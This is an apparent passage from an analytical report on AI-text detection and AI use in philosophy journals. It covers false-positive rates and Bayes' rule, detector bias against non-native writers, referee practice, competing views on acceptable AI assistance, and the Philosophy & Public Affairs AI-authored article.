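A threshold that works for a survey can be unsuitable for accusing an individual author. A survey can correct its total for false positives, but the correction doesn't show which papers were wrongly flagged. An editor with a single flagged paper needs to know how likely it is that its author used no AI.

The false positive rate alone doesn't give the answer, which also depends on how common AI-assisted papers are. Bayes' rule does. With *p* for the prevalence, *s* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, as before, the human-written share of the flagged papers is

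f(1 − p) / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose that 1,100 of 10,000 papers are AI-assisted, which is close to the corrected version of Noichl's figure. With its 99.7% detection rate, the detector flags about 1,097 of them. It also flags 1% of the 8,900 human-written papers, or 89, so 7.5% of the 1,186 flagged papers are human-written. If only 200 of the 10,000 papers are AI-assisted, the detector flags about 199 of them and 98 human-written papers, so about a third of the flagged papers are human-written.

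| Prevalence | Innocent share of flagged papers at a 1% false positive rate | Innocent share at a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7.5% (about 1 in 13) | 0.08% (about 1 in 1,200) |
| 2% | 33% (1 in 3) | 0.5% (about 1 in 200) |

The last column uses Pangram's claimed false positive rate. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by the organizer of a romance book community, misreads this rate as the chance that a human wrote a text that Pangram flags as AI. That reading would be right only if about half of all the texts checked were AI-written.

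The share of flagged papers that are human-written can be higher than the table shows. If the detector catches only 60% of AI-assisted papers, that share rises from 7.5% to 12%. Noichl's 1% false-positive rate may also apply to stretches of text rather than whole papers. A human-written paper scored in five windows, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has up to a 5% chance of getting at least one. If an accuser treated any flagged window as proof, more than a quarter of the accused could be innocent, even if 11% of all papers were AI-assisted.

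An editor usually has some reason to check a particular paper. Suppose that half of the papers a certain referee suspects are AI-assisted. The starting probability is then 50% instead of 11%, and the share of flagged papers that are human-written falls to 1%. But the referee and the detector may both be reacting to the same stiff, formulaic prose. If the detector flags 10% of the human-written papers that the referee suspects, that share rises to 9%.

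"Innocent" here means that the author used no AI. An author who had a model correct the grammar is not innocent in this sense, but may not have broken any rule. The probability of misconduct is therefore lower than the probability of AI assistance, no matter how good the detector is.

### How far to trust the one in 10,000

The right-hand column of the table depends almost entirely on Pangram's figure for its false positive rate. According to the company's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, it measures this rate internally, and the rate varies with the kind of writing. For academic essays it reports 0.004%, or one in 25,000. If the true rate for philosophy articles were one in 1,000, which would still be very good, then at a prevalence of 2% about 1 in 21 flagged papers would be wrongly flagged, instead of 1 in 200.

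Outside tests support the claim for other kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, before the researchers expected any AI text. That matches the claimed rate, although with so few errors the true rate could be three times as high.

Much less testing has been done on philosophical prose. In Leiter Reports' *AI cheating and pangram redux*, Stefan Sciaraffa, a philosopher at McMaster University, says he ran hundreds of his students' essays from 2022 and earlier through Pangram, which flagged none of them. Student essays aren't journal articles, but they have one advantage over published texts because Pangram is unlikely to have trained on them. Sciaraffa wondered whether Pangram might be reading the files' dates, and a reader pointed out that he could find out by pasting an old essay into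 a new file. If "hundreds" means 300, the 3/*n* rule puts the false positive rate below about 1%, which is far from showing that it is as low as one in 10,000.

*Is Pangram useful?* describes a test on 1,030 samples from English translations of Thomas Aquinas's commentaries, chosen because their rigid, technical prose resembles a chatbot's. The samples averaged 58 words, so the results are a poor guide to how Pangram classifies an article more than a hundred times as long.

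Nobody seems to have tested either Pangram or MELD on a large set of philosophy articles of known origin. Confirming a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 articles from before ChatGPT and finding no false positives, which would cost about $150,000 at Pangram's prices. Testing 3,000 articles would be more realistic and could at least show whether the rate is below one in 1,000.

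### An accusation against a junior scholar

In August 2026 an anonymous person accused a junior scholar of using generative AI to write an article in the open-access journal *Political Philosophy*. Brian Leiter linked to the journal's public response in Leiter Reports' *Anonymous person falsely accuses junior scholar of using generative AI* (2026). He called the response appropriate and said people should be "a lot more cautious" with such accusations. This report does not establish what evidence the accuser had, what inquiry the journal made or what its response said, so the word "falsely" rests on Leiter's judgment.

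An anonymous accuser risks very little by being wrong, but a false charge could hurt a junior scholar who is applying for jobs. Outsiders also don't know what the author told the editors about using AI, because the journal's publisher, the Open Library of Humanities, does not require its journals to print an AI declaration with every article. A reader therefore can't conclude from a missing statement that the author hid anything. If the accuser had written privately to the editors, the editors could have checked what the author had told them before the charge became public.

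### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

False accusations would be even more unjust if they fell mainly on one group. The belief that they fall mainly on non-native English speakers comes largely from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

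The likely cause was that these detectors rely on predictability, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of words, which makes their text more predictable. In an experiment that supported this explanation, the detectors flagged significantly fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT gave them more native-sounding vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified them.

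This mechanism doesn't apply everywhere. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. Turnitin, which sells universities software for detecting plagiarism and AI writing, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper raises a similar worry about autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

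Pangram's audits found no such problem. On non-native English texts of at least 300 words, Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.02%, compared with 1.4% for Turnitin. It also flagged none of Liang and colleagues' 91 TOEFL essays, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of 3%. A much larger audit from October 2026 found no false positives in 15,420 documents by students writing in English as a second language, which puts the upper limit at about 2 in 10,000. The company ran these tests itself, but Gross and colleagues' results for dissertations, which are closer to journal articles, support the same conclusion.

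The charge of bias came back that same month over the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, whose Zimbabwean author denies using AI. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) called the wider affair a story about racism, with software lending it "a veneer of objectivity". Bender also criticized Pangram's evidence. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false positives from missed AI texts, and the company publishes case studies that report only one of the two. Bender found its result of zero false positives on 25,996 student essays especially suspect, since a perfect score often means that something went wrong with the test. Some of the essays may have been in the training data, for example.

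In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) replied that a developer can deliberately keep false positives very low by setting a strict threshold and accepting more missed AI texts. Pangram misses AI texts about 40 times as often as it flags human ones. Hullman also noted that Liang and colleagues used a very small sample and didn't test Pangram.

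Hullman cited two checks for racial bias in Pangram. Vauhini Vara, who wrote the *Atlantic* article, ran 25 earlier Caine Prize stories through Pangram, which classified all of them as fully human. *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (Chakrabarty, 2026) tested 187 books by African authors, 97 of them by Zimbabweans, and Pangram found 1% or more AI text in only one. Hullman acknowledged not knowing of any audit that focuses on writers of colour and uses texts of known origin.

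Hullman has the better case on error rates. But a strict threshold doesn't solve the problem Bender raises about training data, because a detector tested on essays it was trained on would do well at almost any threshold. Tests on private writing, such as Sciaraffa's essays, are the best way to address this, and there should be more of these tests.

An unbiased detector can still produce biased results if editors check some groups of authors more than others. Suppose that editors check 1,000 human-written papers by second-language authors, because the prose reads oddly, and only 100 by native speakers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector will wrongly flag ten papers in the first group and one in the second. In the discussion under a Daily Nous post for referees, the philosopher Eli Alshanetsky made the related argument that reputation protects established authors from suspicion, and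 that an editor's sense of human writing is mostly a sense of what insiders sound like. Uneven scrutiny seems a more serious danger than bias in the best current detectors, but Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, repeated the older charge that detectors are biased in BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026).

Correct flags may also fall more often on non-native speakers. One wrote in the same discussion that AI tools fix grammar and make sentences more natural, but can leave the prose looking AI-generated even though the author wrote the paper. Another commenter replied that the prose looks AI-generated because it is. Both can be right, since an author can write a paper and then have AI reword it. If non-native speakers use these tools more, even a perfect detector will flag more of them, and a journal that treats every flag as misconduct will penalize them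 more often.

### What a suspicious referee can do

That discussion appeared in July 2026 under Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* The post advises referees to remember first that they may be mistaken, and that the author may have disclosed a use of AI that the journal allows. They should then pause their work, because suspicion may colour their assessment of the paper. Next, they should gather a few passages that seem AI-written, note briefly why, and send them to the editor. A letter might read like this invented one:

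> I have paused my report because I suspect undisclosed AI use, though I may be wrong. Page 6 credits Frankfurt with a claim that I can't find in the cited article. Section 3 defines an operator and never uses it. I also can't trace the second item in the bibliography. Could you check what the author declared?

An editor can check each of these points even without the referee's ability to recognize chatbot prose. Kenny Easwaran, who has handled about a dozen suspicious papers as an editor, described similar faults, including setting up a formalism and never using it, or promising an argument and never giving it. A letter that mentions only dashes, or sentences of the form "not X but Y", gives the editor much weaker evidence, because philosophers wrote that way long before ChatGPT.

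The post also tells referees not to put the manuscript through a detector, because doing so may breach confidentiality and because detectors may be inaccurate. The concern about accuracy is now weak for the best detectors on long texts, but the concern about confidentiality still holds. Rob Hughes, another commenter, thinks it is unethical to submit someone's unpublished manuscript to a detector without their explicit consent. The BJPS's October 2026 policy forbids referees and editors from sharing any part of a manuscript with AI, "including Pangram".

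A referee could run MELD on a personal computer, so the text never reaches an outside company. But this might still break a rule like the BJPS's, and the false positive rate would probably be much higher than Pangram's. Pasting only the most suspicious paragraph into Pangram would still share part of the manuscript, and the result would be less reliable. One commenter described a blogger's test in which Pangram labelled a hand-written essay fully human, a fragment of it fully AI, and a fragment of that fragment fully human. This is only an anecdote, but Hullman also warns that the audits don't cover judgments about small pieces of a longer text.

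Asking a general-purpose chatbot is riskier still, because a referee who asks only whether a manuscript is AI-written might also learn who wrote it, which would end the anonymity of the review. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the reviewer of 56% of private peer reviews from the text alone.

The editor may not agree with the referee that a paper is AI-written. An associate professor told Daily Nous that after about 20 minutes they were "completely convinced" a submission was mostly or entirely AI-written. The editor was not convinced, and the professor had to write comments for an "author" who might not exist. Some readers would have refused. One suggested recommending rejection and telling the editor that there would be no comments for the author to feed back into the model. Another would have rejected the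 paper as AI-generated.

Hughes considers fabricated references or serious misrepresentation of sources enough to reject a paper. If the paper is merely bad, he would write a short report, reject it for its quality, and perhaps mention his suspicion of AI use in the confidential letter to the editor. He would contact the editor about AI only if the paper has merit and seems to break the journal's rules. Daniel Greco, who has seen suspicious papers as both editor and referee, also recommends rejection on grounds that don't mention AI. So far, the papers that struck him as AI-written have gone on for pages saying very little or had other serious problems.

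Hughes's approach is the most practical because it usually doesn't require proving who wrote the paper. Its weakness, as Daily Nous warns, is that a referee who has decided that a paper is AI-written may judge it to be worse than it is. It would help to list the philosophical faults first and ask whether each would matter in a paper by a trusted colleague.

Readers also disagreed about whether referees should see authors' declarations of AI use. One commenter, Matt L, wanted to see them because they would affect how carefully he checked citations outside his main area. He said he would stop reading a paper if its author denied using AI but cited works that don't exist. Another commenter, Eric, replied that a referee should judge the paper's quality and originality, and that the tools used to produce it are irrelevant. Eric may be right about arguments that the referee can fully assess, but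 referees take many citations on trust, and for those it matters whether a person has read the works.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

**Invented references** are the easiest evidence to check. In July 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article because it cited references that do not exist. An article in *Bioethics* had exposed the problem, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026). The author told the journal that they had written the text themselves and had used generative AI to understand the sources. In its retraction notice, which IFP (2026) reproduced, the journal blamed undeclared AI use and inadequate checking but did not conclude that a model wrote the article. Invented references show that nobody checked the sources and strongly suggest that a model was involved somewhere, but a human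 could still have written the prose. They are usually reason enough for an editor to reject the paper.

A mistake in a reference is much weaker evidence. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that a Swedish national committee dismissed a misconduct case against a professor at Umeå University after claims that her book contained AI-invented references. The professor denied that any were fabricated and spoke of "ordinary editing mistakes". Before making an accusation, a referee should search for the title, the author and the journal issue separately, since this will usually find the article if it is real and only the year is wrong.

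When a text is long and the detector's false positive rate is near one in 10,000, the detector's score can be very strong evidence that a model produced much of the wording, though not that it produced the argument. But the author can't easily contest the score, because the detector gives them nothing to examine like the copied source that a plagiarism checker identifies, which anyone can compare with the paper. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns against accusing a writer on the basis of a detector alone.

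Drafts and version history can show how a text was written. The Caine Prize's investigators spent a month interviewing those involved and examining drafts and document timestamps. They established that the winner had worked on the story for 27 hours, and they let the award stand. Hullman objects that the organizers haven't published their evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Chakrabarty found that Pangram labelled two of the winner's pre-ChatGPT stories fully human, which makes it harder to blame the AI flag on the winning story on the writer's natural style. Nobody has publicly reconciled the Pangram results with the investigators' findings.

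File dates alone prove little because they are easy to change, as a cybersecurity professional pointed out in the discussion of Sciaraffa's test. A history of many small revisions is harder to fake, especially if an online service recorded it. But even a genuine history may cover only part of the process. A philosopher might write for weeks and then have a model rephrase the final version. Then the drafts would be authentic and the detector would also be right. Many honest authors keep no drafts, so a missing history shouldn't count for much against them.

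Only the editor can question the author without breaking anonymity. The most useful questions are about choices in the text. For instance, the editor might ask why the paper says that the friend "neglects" the garden in the example of the neighbour's plants, when the argument is about forgetting. An author who has thought about the case can explain the word or admit that it is a mistake. If the author can't say what the example is for, they probably didn't devise it. Good answers show that the author understands the argument, but a model may still have written it up. Written answers are weaker evidence than a conversation, because a model could write them too.

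## Deciding which uses of AI in philosophical writing are acceptable

An editor who knows that a model helped with a paper still has to decide whether the author did anything wrong. Philosophers disagree about this, and in August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by AI in order to start a debate, as Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking*. The main positions are easier to compare if we apply each of them to the same four cases, using the paragraph about the neighbour's plants:

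- Grammar correction: the author writes the paragraph in English, and a model fixes the articles and verb endings.
- Translation: the author writes it in German, and a model puts it into English.
- Drafting from an outline: the author notes down the thesis, the example and a reply to one objection, and a model writes the prose.
- Supplying the argument: a model thinks of the example and what it proves, and the author writes the prose by hand.

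A paper that a model generates from a one-line prompt combines the last two cases, so objections to either one apply to it.

### Whether it matters who chose the words

Schwitzgebel's case for rejecting AI-written submissions, which Daily Nous presented in July 2026, has three premises:

1. Readers lack the time and expertise to judge every text purely on its merits, so they need other evidence about which texts deserve attention.
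2. A text is more likely to deserve attention if an expert chose the words than if a model chose them and the expert only approved them.
3. A growing part of a journal's job is to give readers this kind of evidence.

Schwitzgebel thinks the second premise would hold even for two texts that were identical word for word. Similarly, if two strangers give you the same directions to the station, you have more reason to trust the one who lives nearby.

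Dale Miller objected that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that authorship hardly matters. Whether he is right depends on how good the refereeing is. Suppose that 30% of papers by human experts and 10% of AI-written papers deserve careful reading, and that a journal accepts 60% of the deserving papers and 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 human-written submissions, it accepts 180 deserving papers and 35 others, so 84% of the accepted papers deserve careful reading. Of 1,000 AI-written submissions, it accepts 60 deserving papers and 45 others, so only 57% of the accepted papers do. Readers of this journal therefore have good reason to care who wrote a paper.

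If the journal accepted only 1% of the undeserving papers, the figures would be 96% and 87%, and authorship would matter much less. Miller's objection therefore holds for journals that almost never publish a weak paper, but other commenters doubted that even the top journals are that reliable. The gap would be wider if fluent prose made weak AI-written papers harder for referees to spot.

The second premise could become false as models improve. In the same discussion, Kenny Easwaran said that someone at OpenAI had told him about using AI to generate about 1,000 mathematics papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. The anecdote is second-hand, but it suggests that a paper with a correct result may still not be worth reading.

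Matthew Braham cited a more famous result, in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Other mathematicians set about checking it, and Braham asked why philosophers should act differently. Patrick Lin answered that philosophers usually have no comparable way to check a claim. Braham replied that they sometimes do, as when they ask whether Kant's formulations of the categorical imperative are equivalent. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore weakest for papers whose reasoning readers can check line by line, and stronger for essays that rely on delicate judgments about cases.

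Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of expert wording but doesn't think journals should require it. He argues that nobody can publicly verify that a human wrote a paper, so the requirement would rest on authors' promises and editors' hunches. Another commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, replied that editors can give authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases and still reject papers in clear ones. Good detectors strengthen this reply, although they can't reliably distinguish a translation from a generated paper.

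Schwitzgebel's argument gives little reason to object to grammar correction, which changes few of the expert's words. A model that translates a paper chooses the English words, but it works from the expert's own, and an expert who reads English well can check the translation. Schwitzgebel's argument applies in full when a model drafts text from an outline, because the expert only approves the wording. It has surprisingly little force when a model supplies the paper's argument and the expert writes it up, because the expert chooses every word.

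### Treating a model like a human helper

Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, starts from the norms that writers already follow. Weinberg (2026) discusses his proposal in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* Van Oosterum's principle is that if it is acceptable to ask a human to do something, then it is, "other things equal", acceptable for a language model to do it. The reasoning is short:

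1. Writers already know roughly what help they may accept from other people, and when they have to give credit for it.
2. Replacing the human helper with a model makes no moral difference in itself.
3. So the same limits apply to help from a model.

Van Oosterum would let a writer use a model to transcribe interviews, raise objections to a thesis, suggest cuts and do a final fact check. The writer remains responsible for any mistakes, as with a human assistant. But a writer may not have a model write an article without acknowledging it, because that means taking credit for work the writer didn't do.

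Van Oosterum also gives a second version, that anything it would be wrong to ask of a human is wrong to ask of a model, and mistakenly calls it equivalent to the first. It would be wrong to make a research assistant proofread the same draft forty times overnight, but it isn't wrong to ask this of ChatGPT, which contradicts the second version and is compatible with the first.

Weinberg combines the two into one rule, that a writer may have AI perform a writing task if and only if the writer may have a human perform it. He drops "other things equal" because the phrase can't mean that humans and models don't differ in any other morally relevant way, since whether they do is what we want to find out. He allows that the rule may have exceptions, and the overworked assistant would be one.

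The second premise is the most open to attack, and one relevant difference is speed. A human ghostwriter might take two months to write a paper that a model can write in minutes. Lin worries that people will use AI to produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Such speed could make a practice harmful even if nobody minded it at human speed. A defender of the principle can reply that the problem is the number of papers, so journals should limit how many each author submits.

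Dan Kaufman, in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), rejects the comparison with research assistants for a different reason. He thinks it ignores the social side of philosophy, and points out that graduate students would lose one of their few sources of income. That would be a loss, but an author who works without an assistant causes the same loss, and few people would call that wrong.

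Crediting a model is harder when it writes a whole paper from an author's outline, because a person who did that would usually be made a co-author. A co-author can answer questions about the paper, take the blame for its mistakes, or refuse to sign it. A model can't do these things in the relevant sense. So either an acknowledgment is enough, or authors can't give the required credit and shouldn't use models this way. Van Oosterum objects to *unacknowledged* writing by a model, which suggests that he would accept an acknowledgment. On that reading, his principle allows grammar correction and translation, as it would from a human editor or translator. It allows a model to draft the paper or supply the argument only if the author acknowledges it.

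### Publishing AI-written papers because they are excellent

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, a draft paper, go further and defend the publication of papers that AI wrote entirely:

1. The main purpose of philosophy journals is to spread excellent philosophy.
2. How a paper came about doesn't determine whether it is excellent.
3. So if AI can write an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it, unless the costs are too high.

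By "excellent" they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. They assume for the sake of argument that AI will be able to write such papers. Their evidence includes *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, an experiment Schwitzgebel helped to run, which tested whether people could tell Daniel Dennett's real answer to a question from four answers by a version of GPT-3 trained on his work. Twenty-five experts on Dennett succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Those were single answers from an old model, and models can now do much more. In *New* (Weinberg 2026), which announced an annual series on the philosophy of AI, the series' editor Seth Lazar took it for granted that AI can produce a "superficially-plausible" philosophy paper at the first attempt, but that is a much lower standard than excellence.

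To support the first two premises, Eva and colleagues imagine a philosopher called Bob who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. Bob explains this in his cover letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should publish the paper, even though Bob made no conscious effort to write it.

Their Sponsorship Model is meant to keep humans involved. At least one person has to read the AI-written paper, check its citations, declare that AI wrote it and vouch for its quality. The paper then goes to human referees in the usual way. The byline might read "Bard via Laura and Bill", Bard being an early Google chatbot. To prevent a flood of submissions, Eva and colleagues suggest several possible limits:

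- A journal reviews only a fixed number of AI-written papers a year.
- Each philosopher sponsors at most one a year.
- Each paper needs at least three sponsors.
- A sponsor can't submit their own work to the same journal for a year.

Limiting each philosopher to one sponsored paper a year would still give referees 5,000 extra papers to read if 5,000 philosophers took part. A fixed number per journal would prevent this, but editors would have to decide which papers to consider before any referee had read them. The last limit is the most promising, because it gives philosophers a reason to sponsor only papers that they value more than their own next submission.

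Eva and colleagues say that the sponsor and the editors could take responsibility for such a paper, and that journals already publish papers by authors who have died. They doubt that AI would crowd humans out of the journals, but say that if it did, philosophers could still teach, talk and write elsewhere, much as people still play chess. The comparison isn't very reassuring for a junior philosopher who needs publications to get tenure. Eva and colleagues expect hiring and tenure committees to start giving more weight to teaching, but concede that some people could suffer before then.

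Kaufman criticizes the first premise. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about free will and the basis of morality for millennia and will never settle on a "pile of truths". He sees philosophy as closer to literature, so it matters whose ideas a paper contains and how that person expresses them. Lazar makes the milder claim that progress in philosophy involves more than collecting true claims. Both points apply more to an essay on the meaning of life than to a proof in decision theory. A reader who values individual voices can also still learn from a good paper that lacks one, so Kaufman's argument supports having some journals for human authors only more strongly than it supports a ban everywhere. Eva and colleagues would allow such journals.

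The more serious, practical difficulty with the Sponsorship Model is that authors can avoid its restrictions by not declaring that AI wrote their papers. Those who do declare it have to accept a limit on submissions and probably get less credit. One commenter on Daily Nous cited a study in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed help from AI. Without a way to find undeclared AI-written papers, the model would mainly restrict honest authors.

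On this view, all four uses are acceptable if the paper is excellent. A paper that a model drafted from an outline would probably need a sponsor or a shared byline, but Eva and colleagues don't specify exactly where co-authorship begins.

### Writing as part of the thinking

A writing coach gives almost the opposite account of what academic publishing is for in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*:

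1. Academic publication exists mainly to expose researchers' work to criticism from qualified peers.
2. Composing paragraphs makes researchers work out how their claims support one another, so that they can later correct one claim without giving up the rest.
3. By signing a paper, researchers present its words as the product of their own minds.

The coach concludes that academics should write their own sentences, and adds that signing a chatbot's text "feels fraudulent" even when the text states their ideas accurately.

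Daniel Kodsi, who edits *The Philosophers' Magazine*, disagrees. He thinks the point of writing is to communicate, and that AI is one more external support, like an editor, a style guide or a stock phrase. Research assistants and referees already shape academic papers, and nobody thinks this makes the papers worthless. The coach replies that readers accept such help because they assume the author meant what the paper says.

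The philosopher Maarten Boudry explains why this presumption matters in *Show Us the Prompts* (2026). Writers always leave some steps of an argument unstated, and readers fill them in by assuming the writer had something sensible in mind. If a model wrote the argument, perhaps nobody had the missing step in mind. A commenter on Daily Nous had noticed the same problem when Claude continued one of their unfinished papers. Some passages were hard to follow, and the commenter had no confidence that they made sense and were worth the effort. Boudry mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who predicts that soon hardly anyone will care about this, and the writer Richard Hanania, who thinks it shouldn't matter even now.

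An author who discloses that a model wrote the prose deceives nobody, which answers the charge of fraud. Disclosure doesn't answer the claim about thinking, because it doesn't help the author understand the argument. But people can also come to understand an argument without writing it up, for example by teaching it for ten years, and an author can type every sentence and still understand very little.

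Having a model draft from an outline is still risky. An outline usually lists the claims but leaves out many of the connections between them, so the model supplies connections that the author would otherwise have had to work out by writing. The coach's argument therefore counts strongly against this use. It doesn't count against grammar correction, and it hardly counts against translation, because the author has already composed the paragraphs in another language. If a model supplies the argument and the author writes it up, the author does the work that the coach values, but would mislead readers by presenting the argument as original.

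### The disadvantage of writing in a second language

A separate argument for AI assistance is that non-native English speakers are underrepresented in published philosophy. Neri Marsili (University of Turin) and Paul Rehren (Max Planck Institute) studied more than 100,000 English-language articles published in over 200 philosophy journals between 1975 and 2021. They describe the results in Daily Nous' *Underrepresentation of Non-Native English Speakers in Philosophy* (2026).

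Marsili and Rehren couldn't look up every author's native language, so they used two proxies: whether the author worked in an English-speaking country and whether the author had earned a PhD in one. Each proxy was right about nine times out of ten in a random sample they checked by hand. They estimated from PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, that 53% of the profession are non-native English speakers. The real share is probably higher, since the directory covers English-speaking countries better than others.

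In the table, 100% means that non-native speakers publish a share of the papers proportional to their numbers. Each row has two figures, one from each proxy.

| Journals | Papers by non-native speakers, relative to their numbers |
|---|---|
| All journals in the study | About 90%, or just over 50% |
| About thirty highly ranked journals | About 50%, or about 25% |
| *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Noûs* and *Journal of Philosophy* | 38%, or 12% |

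If non-native speakers published in proportion to their 53% share of the profession, they would write about 53 of every 100 papers in those last four journals. The figures of 12% and 38% imply that they write between 6 and 20. Their representation has improved since 1975, but more slowly in the top journals than in the others.

To get from these numbers to a case for AI assistance, we need three premises:

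1. Non-native speakers are under-represented in the leading journals.
2. Their English prose is part of the reason.
3. AI polishing or translation would remove some of that disadvantage.

The study strongly supports the first premise but gives weaker support to the second, because its proxies for native language also reflect where people trained and work. A German with a doctorate and a job in the United States counts as a native speaker on both proxies. Professional contacts, choice of topic and the prestige of the author's university could therefore explain some of the gap. To test whether less polished English explains it, Marsili and Rehren checked whether the gap is larger for authors whose first language is very different from English. This report does not establish what they found. The data end in 2021, so they can't show whether ChatGPT has helped.

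Research on scientists gives more direct support for the second premise. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* compared researchers who had published one paper in English. Among non-native speakers from countries with moderate English proficiency, 38.1% said a journal had rejected one of their papers because of the writing, while 14.4% of native speakers said the same. These are the researchers' own explanations, and some rejected papers may have had other faults. Language may matter even more in philosophy because scientists can rely more on mathematics and other shared symbols, as *Epistemic Challenges Faced by Non-native English Speakers* suggests.

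Bias can also come from a reviewer's beliefs about the author. The American Society for Microbiology's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* describes research in which authors who seemed to be native speakers got better ratings, and the difference disappeared when reviewers didn't know who the authors were. AI polishing can't do much about bias based on an author's name or university. But in other studies, subtle features of the English led reviewers to rate the science lower, and anonymous review wouldn't prevent that.

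Van Oosterum's principle strengthens the case for polishing. Taubenheim (2025) notes in *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* that reviewers already tell authors to have a native speaker edit their work. If an author may ask a friend or pay an editor to do this, it is hard to see why an author without the friend or the money may not use a model. Utrecht University's *Non-native English speakers face significant disadvantages in the humanities* reports that the researchers who ran the survey of philosophers recommend that institutions offer both professional proofreading and AI writing tools. They also want editors and referees to focus on substance over style, which would reduce the need for polishing.

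Good AI translation could also let non-native English speakers write philosophy in their own language and still reach English-speaking readers. Daily Nous' *The Hidden Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Philosophy* (2025) reports that almost 90% of non-native speakers in the same survey said that using English so often had interfered with doing philosophy in their own language.

The main objection to translating with AI, made in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, is that every rewrite changes the meaning. Authors who need the most help with English are also the least likely to notice when a model turns "forgets" into "neglects". This is a good reason to check a translation carefully, but not to forbid it, since a human translator can make the same mistake. Many people read a second language better than they write it, so they may catch some changes themselves. An author can also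 ask the model to list and explain every change, or ask a colleague to compare the two versions.

The language argument doesn't justify having a model draft from an outline, because the author could write a full draft in their own language and have a model translate it. It doesn't support using a model's argument at all. Boudry, a non-native speaker, makes a similar distinction. He is grateful for Claude's proofreading but resents discovering that a model wrote an essay meant to persuade him.

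### How the verdicts compare

Most of the verdicts in this table are inferences from the arguments, since their defenders don't discuss exactly these four cases.

| Position | Grammar correction | Translation of one's own draft | Drafting from an outline | Supplying the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert wording as evidence (Schwitzgebel) | Acceptable | Acceptable if the author checks it | Unacceptable | Little objection if the author writes it up |
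| Same rules as for human help (van Oosterum) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if acknowledged | Acceptable if acknowledged |
| Excellence above authorship (Eva and colleagues) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if declared, probably with a sponsor | Acceptable if declared |
| Writing as thinking (Inframethodology) | Acceptable | Acceptable if the author checks it | Unacceptable | Acceptable if acknowledged |
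| Fairness to non-native speakers | Acceptable | Acceptable if the author checks it | No support | No support |

These positions differ more on whether AI may draft a paper from an outline than on whether it may supply the argument. Even the positions that allow AI to supply the argument require the author to disclose it, so there is a strong case against submitting such a paper without disclosure. Whether a journal should publish the paper if the author does disclose it depends mostly on whether the journal's purpose is to spread good arguments or to present philosophers' own thinking.

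A prevalence figure can't settle which uses of AI are acceptable. Noichl's 12% combines grammar correction and translation, which are acceptable under every position in the table, with drafting from an outline, which is unacceptable under some. It leaves out arguments that a model supplied and the author wrote up. MELD might flag every page of a paper that its author wrote in German and had a model translate, but miss a paper whose central idea came from Claude if the author wrote the text.

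## Writing and enforcing a journal's policy on AI text

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that an AI had mostly written, and before the end of August it banned AI-authored content. Any editor who writes a policy on AI text has to decide what to forbid, what authors must disclose, how to screen submissions, how to respond to breaches, and what referees may do with AI.

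### The *Philosophy & Public Affairs* experiment

The article's only listed author is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Svensson (2026) reports in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?") that it came out in July. Most philosophers probably heard of it on 13 August, when Goldstein explained his method in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on Daily Nous. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Goldstein compared himself to "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student.

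A PhD student who did that much would usually be a co-author. Claude isn't one because the journal's publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems as authors. The editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, explained this in an email that Svensson cites. Goldstein credited Claude in the acknowledgments and included a report on how they had worked together. But the journal puts acknowledgments at the end, so a reader could finish the article without knowing that a model wrote most of it.

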